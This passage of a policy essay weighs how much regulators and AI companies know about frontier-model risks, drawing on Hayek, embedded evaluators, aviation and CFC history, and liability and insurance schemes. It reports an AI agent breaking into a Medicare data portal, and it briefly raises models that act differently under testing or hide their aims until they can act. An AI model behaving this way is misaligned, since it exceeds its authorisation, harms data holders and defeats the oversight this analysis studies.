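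Dickinson would rather rely on the general law of negligence, contract and fraud. Courts can apply it to any new technology once somebody has suffered harm, and nobody has to ask permission in advance.

The fire insurance example is about what people want. A regulator does need some idea of how much risk the public will accept, but whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen does not vary from town to town. Dickinson also points out that a century of interest in moderate drinking has not settled whether it is good for people. Nobody knows the answer, and a judge is no better placed to find it than a legislator. Courts are better at extracting information that people withhold, because they can force each side to hand over documents that the opposing lawyers have every reason to read. But courts usually get involved after the damage is done, which is too late for a catastrophe. It is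 soon enough for the printing press, comic books and lifts, which are examples from Dickinson's history of legal overreaction.

### What companies don't know about themselves

Leaving decisions to companies works well only if companies use what their employees know. Gogoll imagines an insurer whose data engineer adds neighbourhood statistics to a system that scores customers, because the statistics improve its predictions. The actuaries know that the scores help set the price of health and life insurance. The lawyers know that many places forbid using race to set prices. The marketing department has been promising fairness. Only someone who put these facts together would see that the company may be charging people more because of their race.

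The engineer thinks in terms of predictive accuracy, so he may never ask whether a design choice wrongs somebody. If he does, his managers may pass the question to the lawyers, who don't understand the system and tell the team to proceed with caution. Gogoll notes that managers can at least detect waste from budgets and performance targets, but no figure inside the company changes when a design choice wrongs somebody. Neither giving engineers more freedom nor moving all decisions to headquarters would fix this.

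He illustrates the loss with invented numbers. Of ten ethically important connections in a decision, six are visible to somebody, three are recognised, and one affects the outcome, so the company fails to act on 90 per cent of them. These numbers don't support his conclusion that fixing only one stage would bring no net improvement. If people recognised all six visible connections and managers still acted on a third of what they heard, two of the ten would affect the outcome instead of one.

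A regulator could supply part of what is missing while knowing far less about the system than the engineer. If the law required insurers to check whether their prices differed by race, the engineer would know which of his thousand details mattered. The law might similarly require AI developers to check whether a model behaves differently when it seems to recognise a test. Frontier developers already employ people to look for such things, so they probably need the prompting less than an insurer would. Gogoll recommends close local inquiry at points of known risk rather than trying to collect everything, and even a small agency could manage inquiries of this kind.

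### Rules and commands

Hayek thought that governments could make good laws without much local knowledge if they kept to general rules. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he compared rules to a highway code and commands to orders telling people where to go. Whoever writes the code has to know that cars will collide if drivers choose their own side of the road, but doesn't have to know where anyone is going. An official who gave each driver a route would need to know about everyone's errands. In a later book that Dickinson quotes, Hayek wrote that such rules must apply to "an unknown and indeterminable number of persons and instances".

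Lawyers draw a different distinction, between precise rules and flexible standards. A speed limit is a precise rule and a ban on driving unreasonably fast is a standard, but both are general rules in Hayek's sense. Dickinson prefers standards for new technology because they let someone who knows more settle the details later. But standards can leave people unsure what the law requires. Montana relied on such a standard for speeding from 1995 until its supreme court found it too vague in 1998.

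How much a regulator has to know depends on which of these powers it uses:

| Measure | What officials decide | What they have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report incidents | What counts as an incident | Which events matter to the public |
| Duty to test | Which dangers every developer must test for | Which dangers are plausible and whether any test can detect them |
| Licence with published conditions | Whether a model meets the conditions | Which test results are good enough |
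| Licence at officials' discretion | Whether each model is safe enough | How that model will behave in use |
| Order to one company | What the company must do | The company's own circumstances |

Licensing can therefore resemble a general rule or a series of commands. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which could resemble either one, depending on how the regulator wrote the conditions. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal standards, so it avoids part of this difficulty but gives officials less to enforce.

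Precise tests would go out of date quickly. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, according to Hashim and colleagues. If the trend that Kinniment and colleagues found continued for that long, a time horizon of 27 hours would double five times to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. A statute that prescribed today's tests would probably be useless by then. A statute that required testing for a named danger but let evaluators choose the test would be more likely to last.

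A law for frontier developers is also less general than it sounds, because lawmakers could list the companies it would cover. Those companies know they would be covered, so each can lobby over the clause that affects it most.

Blocking a dangerous model, as all three bills would allow, is a command to one company, but stopping an activity usually takes less knowledge than running it.

Park (2026), in *The Knowledge Problem and AI Governance*, considers the opposite kind of order, one to remove safeguards. Anthropic had a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. In late February 2026, the department demanded that the company lift its restrictions and allow military use of its models for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic refused, the department designated it a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually applies to foreign adversaries.

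Park argues that officials were replacing judgments that depended on continual testing with a blanket directive. Something can be legal and still be technically reckless, and the people who test a model are best placed to know when it is. This argument is persuasive for questions such as how often the model makes mistakes at a particular task, but less so for whether a government should use AI to watch its own citizens. Engineers have no special local knowledge about that, and voters may reasonably want their representatives to decide it. The military also knows things about its operations that Anthropic doesn't. The department could have cancelled the contract, as any dissatisfied customer might, but the designation punished the company for its answer.

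Park thinks Hayek's argument is not enough. Letting companies govern AI because they know the most about it may give them enormous power over everyone else, and he uses Marx to explain why that would be unstable. He favours general rules, made democratically, that forbid the most dangerous uses and leave technical judgments to the experts. This division of labour is sensible as long as the experts' employer can afford to lose business when they say no.

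### Evaluators inside the companies

An overseer can send people into companies instead of asking the companies for reports. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to that of employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

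METR spent two months studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for a little over eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It saw internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

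Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the inside information seems to have changed some experts' minds. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A few visiting evaluators learned enough in one autumn to question the company's reading of its own evidence, which counts against the strongest form of the dispersal premise.

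Being on site may also help evaluators acquire tacit knowledge. Gogoll cites a study of 46 small and medium-sized software companies in which people acquired it mainly through good social contact and much less through formal procedures. An evaluator who talks to engineers every day may learn which results they privately distrust, information that no reporting form would have covered.

The public learned much less than METR did, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they rested partly on redacted evidence. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the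 redacted evidence. That would give legislators the evidence without revealing it to rivals, provided the legislators kept it secret. Governments already get some of METR's expertise, since it works with Britain's AI Security Institute and advises the European AI Office, but they presumably don't get what it learns in confidence about individual companies.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Four organisations are less likely than one to miss a problem. But each works within an agreed scope, so they could all miss a danger that becomes apparent only when someone combines their findings. METR now works inside both companies, which lets it make comparisons that neither company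 could make alone, but any blind spot it has will affect its work at both.

Under the SAFE AI Act, resident government evaluators would report to an agency with the power to act, and a developer could not end the arrangement when it became inconvenient. The obvious weakness is a lack of expertise. Dickinson cites a 2025 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, that the federal government is severely short of staff who know about AI. The independent verification organisations in the other two bills can pay more than the civil service, but they would need protection from the companies they inspect, especially if those companies chose and paid them.

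Regulators with access to information may also fail to act on it. The Federal Reserve had examiners at Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023. The Fed's own review found that they had identified some of the bank's weaknesses but had not done enough to get them fixed.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

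This case has very little to do with Hayek, because the essential facts (which portal was involved, the date, and what the agent did there) would have fitted into an email. If OpenAI knew them in June, a duty to notify the victim within a few days would have solved the problem. If OpenAI didn't notice until September, a duty to notify would have failed on its own, and the useful rule would have been to require developers to monitor their agents more closely. Both rules are general, and a legislature could write them without knowing how the agent worked.

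The delay mattered even though the damage was small. OpenAI could explain what its agent had been trying to do, but Australian officials knew what the portal contained and who might suffer if the data spread. For three months, those officials had no reason to investigate. An evaluator inside a company in San Francisco might not have helped them, since they might report only to the company or to the US government. Most governments have no frontier developer on their territory, so prompt notification is probably more useful to them than resident examiners.

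### One state-led project

A government could also try to learn what AI companies know by merging them into the country's only AGI project and running it itself. Its managers could see which experiments each company had tried and abandoned, so fewer teams would repeat failed work. Anthropic's stated reason for redacting METR's findings would also be much weaker, because disclosing them could no longer speed up a domestic rival. But foreign rivals would remain, and the government might well classify more than companies now withhold.

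Merging the companies would not automatically bring their knowledge together. Gogoll's insurer already employed everyone who knew part of the answer. A much larger organisation has more departments between the person who notices a problem and the person who can stop the work.

Comparing rival developers also helps with measurement. METR used an index of benchmark results on which Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If Anthropic had been the only developer, nobody would have seen this discrepancy.

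The strongest argument for a single project is that it could pause if a test produced an alarming result. Its directors could spend six months investigating without losing customers to a less cautious competitor. A regulator could get some of the same benefit by imposing the delay on every company. In its note on a single Western project, Forethought is also unsure that a merger would reduce racing overall, since China might respond by speeding up.

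A state project would also lack an independent overseer. Park worries that political and technological power begin to merge when a government can threaten a company into compliance. In a state project they would be merged from the start, and the officials who wrote the safety rules and the managers who had to follow them would answer to the same government.

The earlier literature on centralisation was mostly about international institutions. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, drew on the history of other international regimes to ask whether the world needed one organisation to govern AI. They thought a central body would have more political power and avoid duplicated effort, but might be slow and brittle, and might have to choose between weak rules that many countries would accept and strict rules that few would. They expected the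 outcome to depend on the body's design, and warned that locking in an inadequate institution could be worse than leaving governance fragmented. They wrote before frontier developers were nearly as important as they are now, and they considered a body that would govern AI, not build it. Lock-in is probably a greater danger for a project that builds AI, because a legislature can amend an agency's powers, but it would be very hard to separate several companies once they had pooled their staff, chips and models.

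## Harms that markets do not price

The main objection to leaving AI safety to independent actors is that a frontier developer may have little reason to act on what it knows about its own models, even though it usually knows more about them than any official does. Someone who raises this objection can accept the dispersal premise and reject the other two. No price rises as a catastrophe becomes more likely, so nothing prompts people to take more care. If the catastrophe happens, most of the loss falls on people who had no say in the decision, and the damage may be too great for anyone to learn from.

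### The safety loop

Markets supply a great deal of safety. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, attributes this to a "safety loop". When a product hurts its buyers, they can see what hurt them and stop buying it, so its maker has to fix it or lose business to a competitor with a safer one. Food and toys are mostly safe for this reason, with some help from regulators. Companies often remove a danger before the product goes on sale because they know they would otherwise lose customers.

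Nielsen thinks the loop already works for part of AI safety. For example, developers train models on human ratings of the models' answers, partly because customers want assistants that behave acceptably.

The loop tends to fail when harm arrives late, is hard to measure or is spread thinly over many people. Nielsen thinks it is too simple to call all such cases externalities, as economists often do. Added sugar, one of his examples, harms the person who eats it, but too slowly to affect what they buy next week. His two most detailed examples are an airliner and a refrigerant, and both histories are more complicated than his short accounts of them.

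### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner in May 1952. Exactly a year later, one broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta, killing all 43 people on board. Another broke up near Elba in January 1954 and a third near Naples that April, killing another 56 people. Nielsen writes that sales never recovered, and that rival manufacturers learned from the crashes how to build much safer jets.

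Airliner crashes are highly visible, but people still took a long time to understand why the Comet was crashing. According to *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, Indian investigators blamed the first crash on the storm. After the second, de Havilland modified every part it thought might have failed. It did not suspect metal fatigue in the cabin, because a test cabin had survived 16,000 pressure cycles and the aircraft only had to last for 10,000 flights. The Comets returned to service in March 1954, and the Naples crash followed 16 days later.

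The test was misleading because De Havilland had earlier pumped the same cabin up to twice its working pressure, which happened to make the metal around its squarish windows more resistant to fatigue. Cabins in service had never had this treatment and could wear out after about 1,000 flights. Investigators found the weakness by putting a used Comet in a tank of water and varying the pressure until the cabin split at the corner of a window.

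The market did not find and fix this fault by itself. According to Hansard (1955), the official record of the British Parliament, the responsible minister credited the discovery to the Royal Navy, which had salvaged the wreckage, and to a government laboratory. The main customer, the state-owned airline BOAC, was thinking of ordering more Comets. Nielsen writes that the Comet was discontinued, but a later version was carrying passengers four years after the Naples crash. In 1956 British rules began to require fatigue tests on a cabin not already used for strength tests. Passengers' fear gave everyone a strong motive to solve the problem, but passengers could not have found the crack themselves.

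### The refrigerant

The safety loop worked very well at first in refrigeration. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers had good reason to want something safer. In December 1930, as Phillips recounts in *Du Pont Introduces Freon*, the American chemical company Du Pont introduced Freon, one of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are neither toxic nor flammable.

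Nobody knew until 1974 that CFCs destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects living things from ultraviolet light. The chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland then warned that losing even 10 per cent of the ozone could cause up to 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States alone. Someone who bought a can of hairspray containing CFCs bore almost none of the harm it did, and nobody could have traced a particular cancer to a particular can.

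Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) describe the CFC industry's conduct in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*. Some of them helped to run the treaty that eventually dealt with CFCs, so they are not neutral, but they do credit the industry for funding research. Du Pont called manufacturers together in 1972, before anyone had evidence of harm, and 19 companies went on to fund at least $20 million of research. After 1974, CFC manufacturers also paid for full-page advertisements that questioned the science, and a trade magazine suggested that Molina and Rowland were Soviet agents.

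Consumers responded to the warning even though it hardly concerned their own safety. When campaigners called for a boycott, the household products company SC Johnson switched to other propellants and advertised the change. Almost every American company had given up CFC sprays by the time federal agencies banned most of them in 1978. Publicity can evidently make a market respond to a distant harm when substitutes are cheap, as these were. Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners said they had no safe substitute and kept denying the science into the late 1980s.

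In 1981 researchers at several Antarctic stations recorded a drop in ozone of about 20 per cent. None of them published the result that year or asked the other stations whether they had seen the same thing. British scientists did not raise the alarm until 1985. The knowledge was dispersed across the stations, and nothing prompted the people who had it to compare readings. An office that only collected everyone's readings might have noticed the hole years earlier.

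The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987 by 24 countries and the European Commission, began to restrict CFCs. By 2017 the world had phased out 99 per cent of the substances the treaty controls. Nielsen notes that Du Pont supported the change partly out of self-interest, because it had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier and was ready to sell them.

### A month's head start

Unlike buyers of hairspray, buyers of airline tickets bore the risk themselves. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this difference can matter for AI. Suppose a developer can earn an extra $100 million by releasing a model a month early, but skipping the last month of tests adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that does $10 trillion of harm. The developer can't lose more than the $50 billion it owns.

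| Millions of dollars | Developer | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from early release | 100 | 100 |
| Loss if the accident happens | 50,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Expected loss (1 in 10,000 of that) | 5 | 1,000 |
| Expected result | +95 | −900 |

More knowledge would not change the developer's decision. Even if it knows the risk exactly, it gains from an early release whenever the chance of an accident is below 1 in 500, while society gains only if the chance is below 1 in 100,000. The developer also has little reason to pay for safety. A test that cost $10 million and halved the risk would spare society $500 million in expected harm but save the developer only $2.5 million.

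The table leaves out whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay. If having the model a month sooner were worth another $900 million to them, which is possible for a very popular product, early release would break even for society. The example shows that the developer would make the same choice whether or not customers gained that much. It doesn't show that early releases are usually wrong.

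### Why the developer's sums come out wrong

Some of the gap exists because outsiders bear the harm. A developer may lose nothing when its model harms strangers, if the law doesn't make it pay or nobody can trace the harm. If an accident did $40 billion of damage, courts could in principle correct this by charging the developer the full amount.

They could not do so for an accident that did $10 trillion of harm, because the developer's $50 billion would cover only half of 1 per cent of it. Once an accident is bad enough to bankrupt the developer, one ten times worse would cost it nothing more. Richer companies have more reason to be careful. If the developer were worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was when it went public, and stood to lose all of it, its expected loss would be $150 million and it would do better to wait. In a catastrophe that killed everyone, the company's executives would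 die too, so they have a reason to be careful that does not appear in the company's accounts. But people who run AI companies may be unusually likely to think that the risk is small.

Even a developer that paid for all the harm it caused would spend too little on safety research, because much of the knowledge it produces is a public good. Suppose a new method for detecting deceptive models costs $30 million to develop and would save each of five developers $10 million. Together they would save $50 million, but none would pay for it alone, and each would prefer to wait for another to publish it.

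Competition can also make a cautious company lose sales to a careless one. Suppose two developers would each earn $100 million if both finished their tests before release. If only one skips them, it releases sooner and takes $60 million of the other's sales. Skipping the tests also costs a developer $5 million in expected losses, as in the earlier example. The table shows what one developer can expect to earn.

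| | Rival tests | Rival skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | $100m | $40m |
| Developer skips tests | $155m | $95m |

Skipping the tests pays each developer $55 million more than testing, whatever its rival does. So both skip them, and each ends up $5 million worse off than if both had tested, while outsiders bear almost $2 billion of expected harm. The developers could promise each other to test, but each would gain by breaking the promise. A rule that bound both would benefit them and everyone else.

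Nielsen doubts that good intentions can withstand this pressure for long. He expects the companies that put growth first to dominate eventually, and any safety work that slows their growth to dwindle. That may well be true over decades. But if the most dangerous models arrive within a few years, this may not have time to happen, and the intentions of the people now in charge could matter a good deal.

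He also argues that safety work that customers pay for can speed up AI development. Better-behaved models attract more customers, whose money funds more powerful models, much as CFCs were easier to put in people's kitchens because they were non-toxic refrigerants. In his view, even models that obey their users could lead to catastrophe, since some users want terrible things. These arguments are a good reason not to treat commercial safety work as sufficient, but a weaker reason to think it does more harm than good, because badly behaved models would probably attract plenty of customers too.

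### Errors that nobody can repeat

Trial and error works only if people survive the errors and can learn from them. Ninety-nine people died in three Comet airliner crashes, and engineers used what they learned from the wrecks to make later aircraft safer. An AI catastrophe might leave nobody to learn from it, or leave the survivors unable to use the lesson.

People also learn very little from experience about the risk of a rare disaster before one happens. Suppose developers make 1,000 releases, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe. The chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is about 90 per cent. If the risk were ten times smaller, that chance would be 99 per cent. A thousand uneventful releases would therefore hardly help anyone to tell the two risks apart.

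Defenders of trial and error can reply that large accidents often follow smaller ones. The Comet crashes had no such forerunners, but according to the FAA they served as warnings about fatigue in later aircraft. If AI systems fail in small ways before they fail in large ones, many independent developers and users may notice and correct the problem in time. This is probably true of ordinary unreliability, but much less likely for a model that hides its aims until it can act on them, since it would behave well while people could still learn from its mistakes.

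Experience can also mislead people about something new. Nielsen recalls Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy and knew the navy's weapons well. Leahy predicted the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he spoke "as an expert in explosives". He had the kind of knowledge that Hayek thought planners overlooked, but it came from conventional explosives.

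Damage to the ozone layer can be reversed, but only very slowly. In 2026, 39 years after the Montreal Protocol, the Antarctic ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US agency that studies the oceans and atmosphere, reports that the hole covered on average more than twice the area of the United States. Unusual weather enlarged it, and scientists still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century. People could correct this mistake because the damage built up slowly enough for them to notice it, argue about it and negotiate a treaty.

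### What Hayek conceded

Hayek knew that prices leave out some harms. In *The Road to Serfdom* he wrote that private property and competition are useful mainly because an owner gains from the good his property does and suffers for the damage it causes others. If nobody can charge him for the damage, prices stop being a reliable guide. His examples were deforestation, certain methods of farming, and factory smoke and noise. He wrote that in such cases "we must find some substitute for the regulation by the price mechanism". He also considered it well known that competition does not adequately solve many of the problems of living close together in towns.

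Hayek had no objection in principle to safety rules. He thought a government could ban a poisonous substance, or require special precautions in its use, without damaging competition, as long as the rule affected all producers equally and officials did not use it to control prices or quantities indirectly. A rule that met these conditions only had to have benefits that exceeded its costs.

In a later chapter Hayek added that communal action should "undoubtedly" be taken where it can mitigate disasters that individuals can neither guard against nor provide for. He was thinking of earthquakes and floods, so applying this to AI extends his point beyond what he had in mind. But it would be odd to support public protection against natural disasters and oppose it for disasters that a company might cause.

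Hayek put firm limits on these concessions. He insisted that the need for regulation where competition cannot work does not justify suppressing competition where it can. He also warned that a mixture of competition and central direction could be worse than either alone, and he accepted planning only when it helped competition to function. His conditions would fairly easily allow a duty on every developer to test for a particular danger, but not a government office that decided which company could train which model.

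People who cite Hayek against all AI regulation are therefore claiming more than he did. But his test for a safety rule, whether its benefits exceed its costs, works only if someone can compare the two.

### Can a regulator calculate?

A follower of Hayek can argue that this difficulty also applies to regulators. To rule on the early release, a regulator would need to know the chance of an accident and how much harm it would do, and market prices don't provide that information. If both sides lack a price signal, the objection gives no reason to prefer the regulator.

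Climate policy supports this reply. US officials have tried to estimate, in dollars, the harm done by a tonne of carbon dioxide. By Nielsen's rough figures, the estimate was $50 under President Obama, less than $10 under President Trump and more than $200 under President Biden. Politics may explain some of the variation, but the two Democratic administrations still differed by a factor of four. Carbon dioxide is also a comparatively easy case, since everyone agrees on how to measure a tonne of it.

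The history of CFCs supports the reply only up to 1974. Until then governments knew no more about the danger than Du Pont did, and a regulator in 1930 would surely have welcomed Freon. After Molina and Rowland published their warning that year, governments and manufacturers had the same evidence, but the manufacturers stood to lose money if people believed it.

The Hayekian reply deals with missing signals but not with bad incentives, which are a separate problem. The developer in the example releases its model early even when it knows the risk precisely. An official with a much vaguer idea of the risk might still decide better, because she has no reason to ignore 99.5 per cent of the harm. But she may refuse releases too often, because people will blame her for an accident she allowed but seldom for a useful model she delayed.

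She may also need less knowledge than the reply assumes. In the example, she only has to judge whether the chance of an accident is above 1 in 100,000. If she is confident that it is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20,000, she can refuse without a more precise estimate. Someone directing the whole field would have to rank research on the inner workings of models against research on enforcing treaties and hundreds of other projects. If the value of each project were uncertain by a factor of 20, the ranking would be almost meaningless.

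The Montreal Protocol worked in much this way. Its members restricted the chemicals, took advice on the pace from panels that included industry experts, and let companies decide how to comply. They never had to agree on a price for the ozone layer or work out what each factory should do. According to Andersen and colleagues, only about 15 per cent of the old uses switched to other fluorinated chemicals. The rest were replaced by entirely different technologies, avoided through better containment, or dropped because people could do without the product.

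CFCs were convenient to limit, though. They were identifiable chemicals that could be measured by weight, and almost all the countries that made them in quantity signed the treaty. Nobody can measure an AI model's danger that way, and Nielsen points out that a system can look safe while containing a serious hidden danger. An official's estimate of the risk might run from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 million. The limit of 1 in 100,000 would then fall in the middle of her range, and she would have to guess whether the model met it. For the newest models, officials may lack even the modest knowledge needed to set a limit.

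### One error for everyone

When a central body guesses wrong, everyone may suffer from the same mistake. When de Havilland designed the Comet, the rules did not account for how repeated pressurisation wears out a cabin. De Havilland went well beyond the required tests and still missed the flaw. It relied on replacing or repairing critical parts before they wore out, while Boeing and others designed their aircraft so that the rest of the structure could carry the load if one part cracked. If a single national project had built every jet on de Havilland's principle, all of the jets could have had the same weakness.

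Governments could have made a similar mistake with CFCs by mandating a particular substitute. The treaty restricted CFCs without prescribing a replacement, although Nielsen describes it as mandating a switch to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs do little harm to ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the treaty's members agreed to phase them down. If governments had made everyone use HFCs, many more factories would have had to change their equipment twice, and HFCs would have caused more warming in the meantime. The treaty also began with weak controls, which its members tightened repeatedly as they learned more. A regulator can likewise forbid a harm without prescribing the remedy, and revise its rules often.

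Whether one large error is worse than several independent ones depends partly on whether people can survive them. Suppose anyone who assesses a certain dangerous model has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it safe. If five developers could each build and release it, the chance that at least one does so is 41 per cent. This is another instance of the unilateralist's curse. If a single state project decides for everyone, the chance is 10 per cent. If the five developers remain but a regulator must also approve the release, the chance falls to 4 per cent, because the regulator and at least one developer must both be wrong.

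That last figure assumes that the regulator and the developers judge independently. If the regulator relies on the developers' own tests, or the developers check less carefully because they expect the regulator to catch any problem, much of the advantage disappears. A veto can also block safe models. If the regulator wrongly rejects one safe model in ten, nobody can use that model, whereas five independent developers would hardly ever all reject it. A veto is therefore reasonable for models that might cause a catastrophe, but far too restrictive for the rest.

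## Liability, insurance, taxes and fixed limits

An authority that can't judge every release can still make developers pay for the risks they create, or cap the total amount of some hazard, and let them find the cheapest way to be safe. Engineers would then use their local knowledge to protect outsiders as well, much as users of tin economise when its price rises. But somebody has to set the charge or the cap, and what they need to know differs greatly between instruments.

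### Paying for harm afterwards

Liability requires very little of an authority in advance. A court acts only after somebody is hurt, when it determines who caused the harm and how large it was. Under negligence law, it must also decide whether the developer took reasonable care, which means judging safeguards that the developer understands far better. Under strict liability, the developer pays however careful it was, so no outsider has to define careful engineering. The developer decides that for itself, and has a reason to buy any safeguard that costs less than the damages it would prevent. The dispersal premise is therefore a reason to prefer strict liability to the negligence law that Dickinson favours.

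The law professor Gabriel Weil has made the fullest case for relying on tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs. Other scholars had argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability deals directly with the core problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people.

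The Trump administration also favors liability, mainly as an alternative to new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks existing liability law would work better than new regulation. Legal experts doubt that existing law is strong enough. Few precedents establish how careful a developer has to be, or whether the developer or the business using an AI agent pays when the agent goes rogue.

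Several bills would settle some of this. Hashim and colleagues call the liability part of the SAFE AI Act draft ambitious because it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This provision targets externalities, and a developer could not escape liability by saying that it never meant the model to break into a system. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senate negotiators have discussed a duty of care for AI companies (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).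 Such a duty would probably bring back the question of how much care is enough.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would make frontier developers strictly liable if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured or sickened at least 500, did more than $1 billion of property damage in a year, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Its suggested threshold would cover companies that have used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic) in a training run. Victims could collect full damages from any developer that had contributed to the model, and the developers would then divide the cost among themselves.

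The model bill exempts businesses that only use a model, because they have limited ability to test it. That is a fair point about the model's inner workings, but a hospital that lets an agent delete patient records knows things about its own systems that the developer doesn't, and it should have a reason to use that knowledge. The bill partly allows for this by leaving such businesses liable under other laws. The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 Senate Judiciary Committee bill, has separate sections on the liability of developers and of the businesses that deploy their systems.

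But as in the release example, no form of liability can make a developer pay more than it has. Weil therefore argues in Noema that direct liability is ineffective for risks too large to insure.

### Large awards for small accidents

Weil's remedy is punitive damages, which a court adds to ordinary compensation. He would use them in "near miss" cases, where an AI system does modest harm in a way that suggests it could have done far more. The developer would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, because it could not afford the full damages afterward.

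The developer in the earlier release example has $50 billion and creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of $10 trillion of harm. The harm it could not pay for has an expected cost of $995 million. Suppose the same flaw also has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a small accident that does $20 million of damage. If the court adds $19.9 billion to the award for the small accident, the developer's expected costs rise by 0.05 × $19.9 billion. This equals the missing $995 million, so releasing early is no longer profitable.

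The developer still chooses how to reduce the risk, but a jury now has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The jury would know more than a regulator did beforehand, because an accident has happened and lawyers have examined the company's documents, but its estimate could still easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The award in the example is also 995 times the actual damage, and in 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional.

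The method works only if small accidents are fairly common. If the small accident had only a 1 in 100 chance of happening, the extra award would have to be $99.5 billion, twice what the developer owns. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability does not handle catastrophes well when they are unlikely to give any warning. A catastrophe caused by a model that hides its aims until it can act on them would be one of these. He also thinks it would be wrong to make a leading company pay for the harm it does by causing its rivals to hurry.

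Developers might also prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings without reducing the risk of catastrophe. A filter that stopped nine out of ten small accidents would save the developer almost $900 million in expected awards, even if a catastrophe remained just as likely. Weil acknowledges this problem in the discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would make punitive damages depend heavily on how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. That is the right test in principle, but researchers would often disagree about the answer.

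### What insurers will cover

Compulsory insurance gives the job of estimating risk to companies that lose money when they get it wrong. The law sets the amount of cover, and insurers compete to price it. An insurer can charge a developer less after a favorable inspection, so the premium acts as a price signal before any accident happens. According to Harvard College (2026), which hosted a talk by Weil in February, his proposals now combine strict liability and punitive damages with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

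Insurers are moving in the opposite direction. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in August that insurers seemed to be preparing to exclude AI risk. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found that by November exclusions were spreading through general business policies and policies that cover professional mistakes. A refusal to insure is some signal of risk, but a blanket exclusion treats careful and careless companies alike, so it gives neither any reason to improve.

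AI accidents may not be independent, which would make them harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $10 million loss each year. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year and will almost never see more than 20. If all the businesses use the same model and a single flaw affects them together, the insurer will owe nothing in most years but has a 1 per cent chance each year of owing $10 billion. The average loss is $100 million a year in both cases, but a $10 billion loss could bankrupt the insurer.

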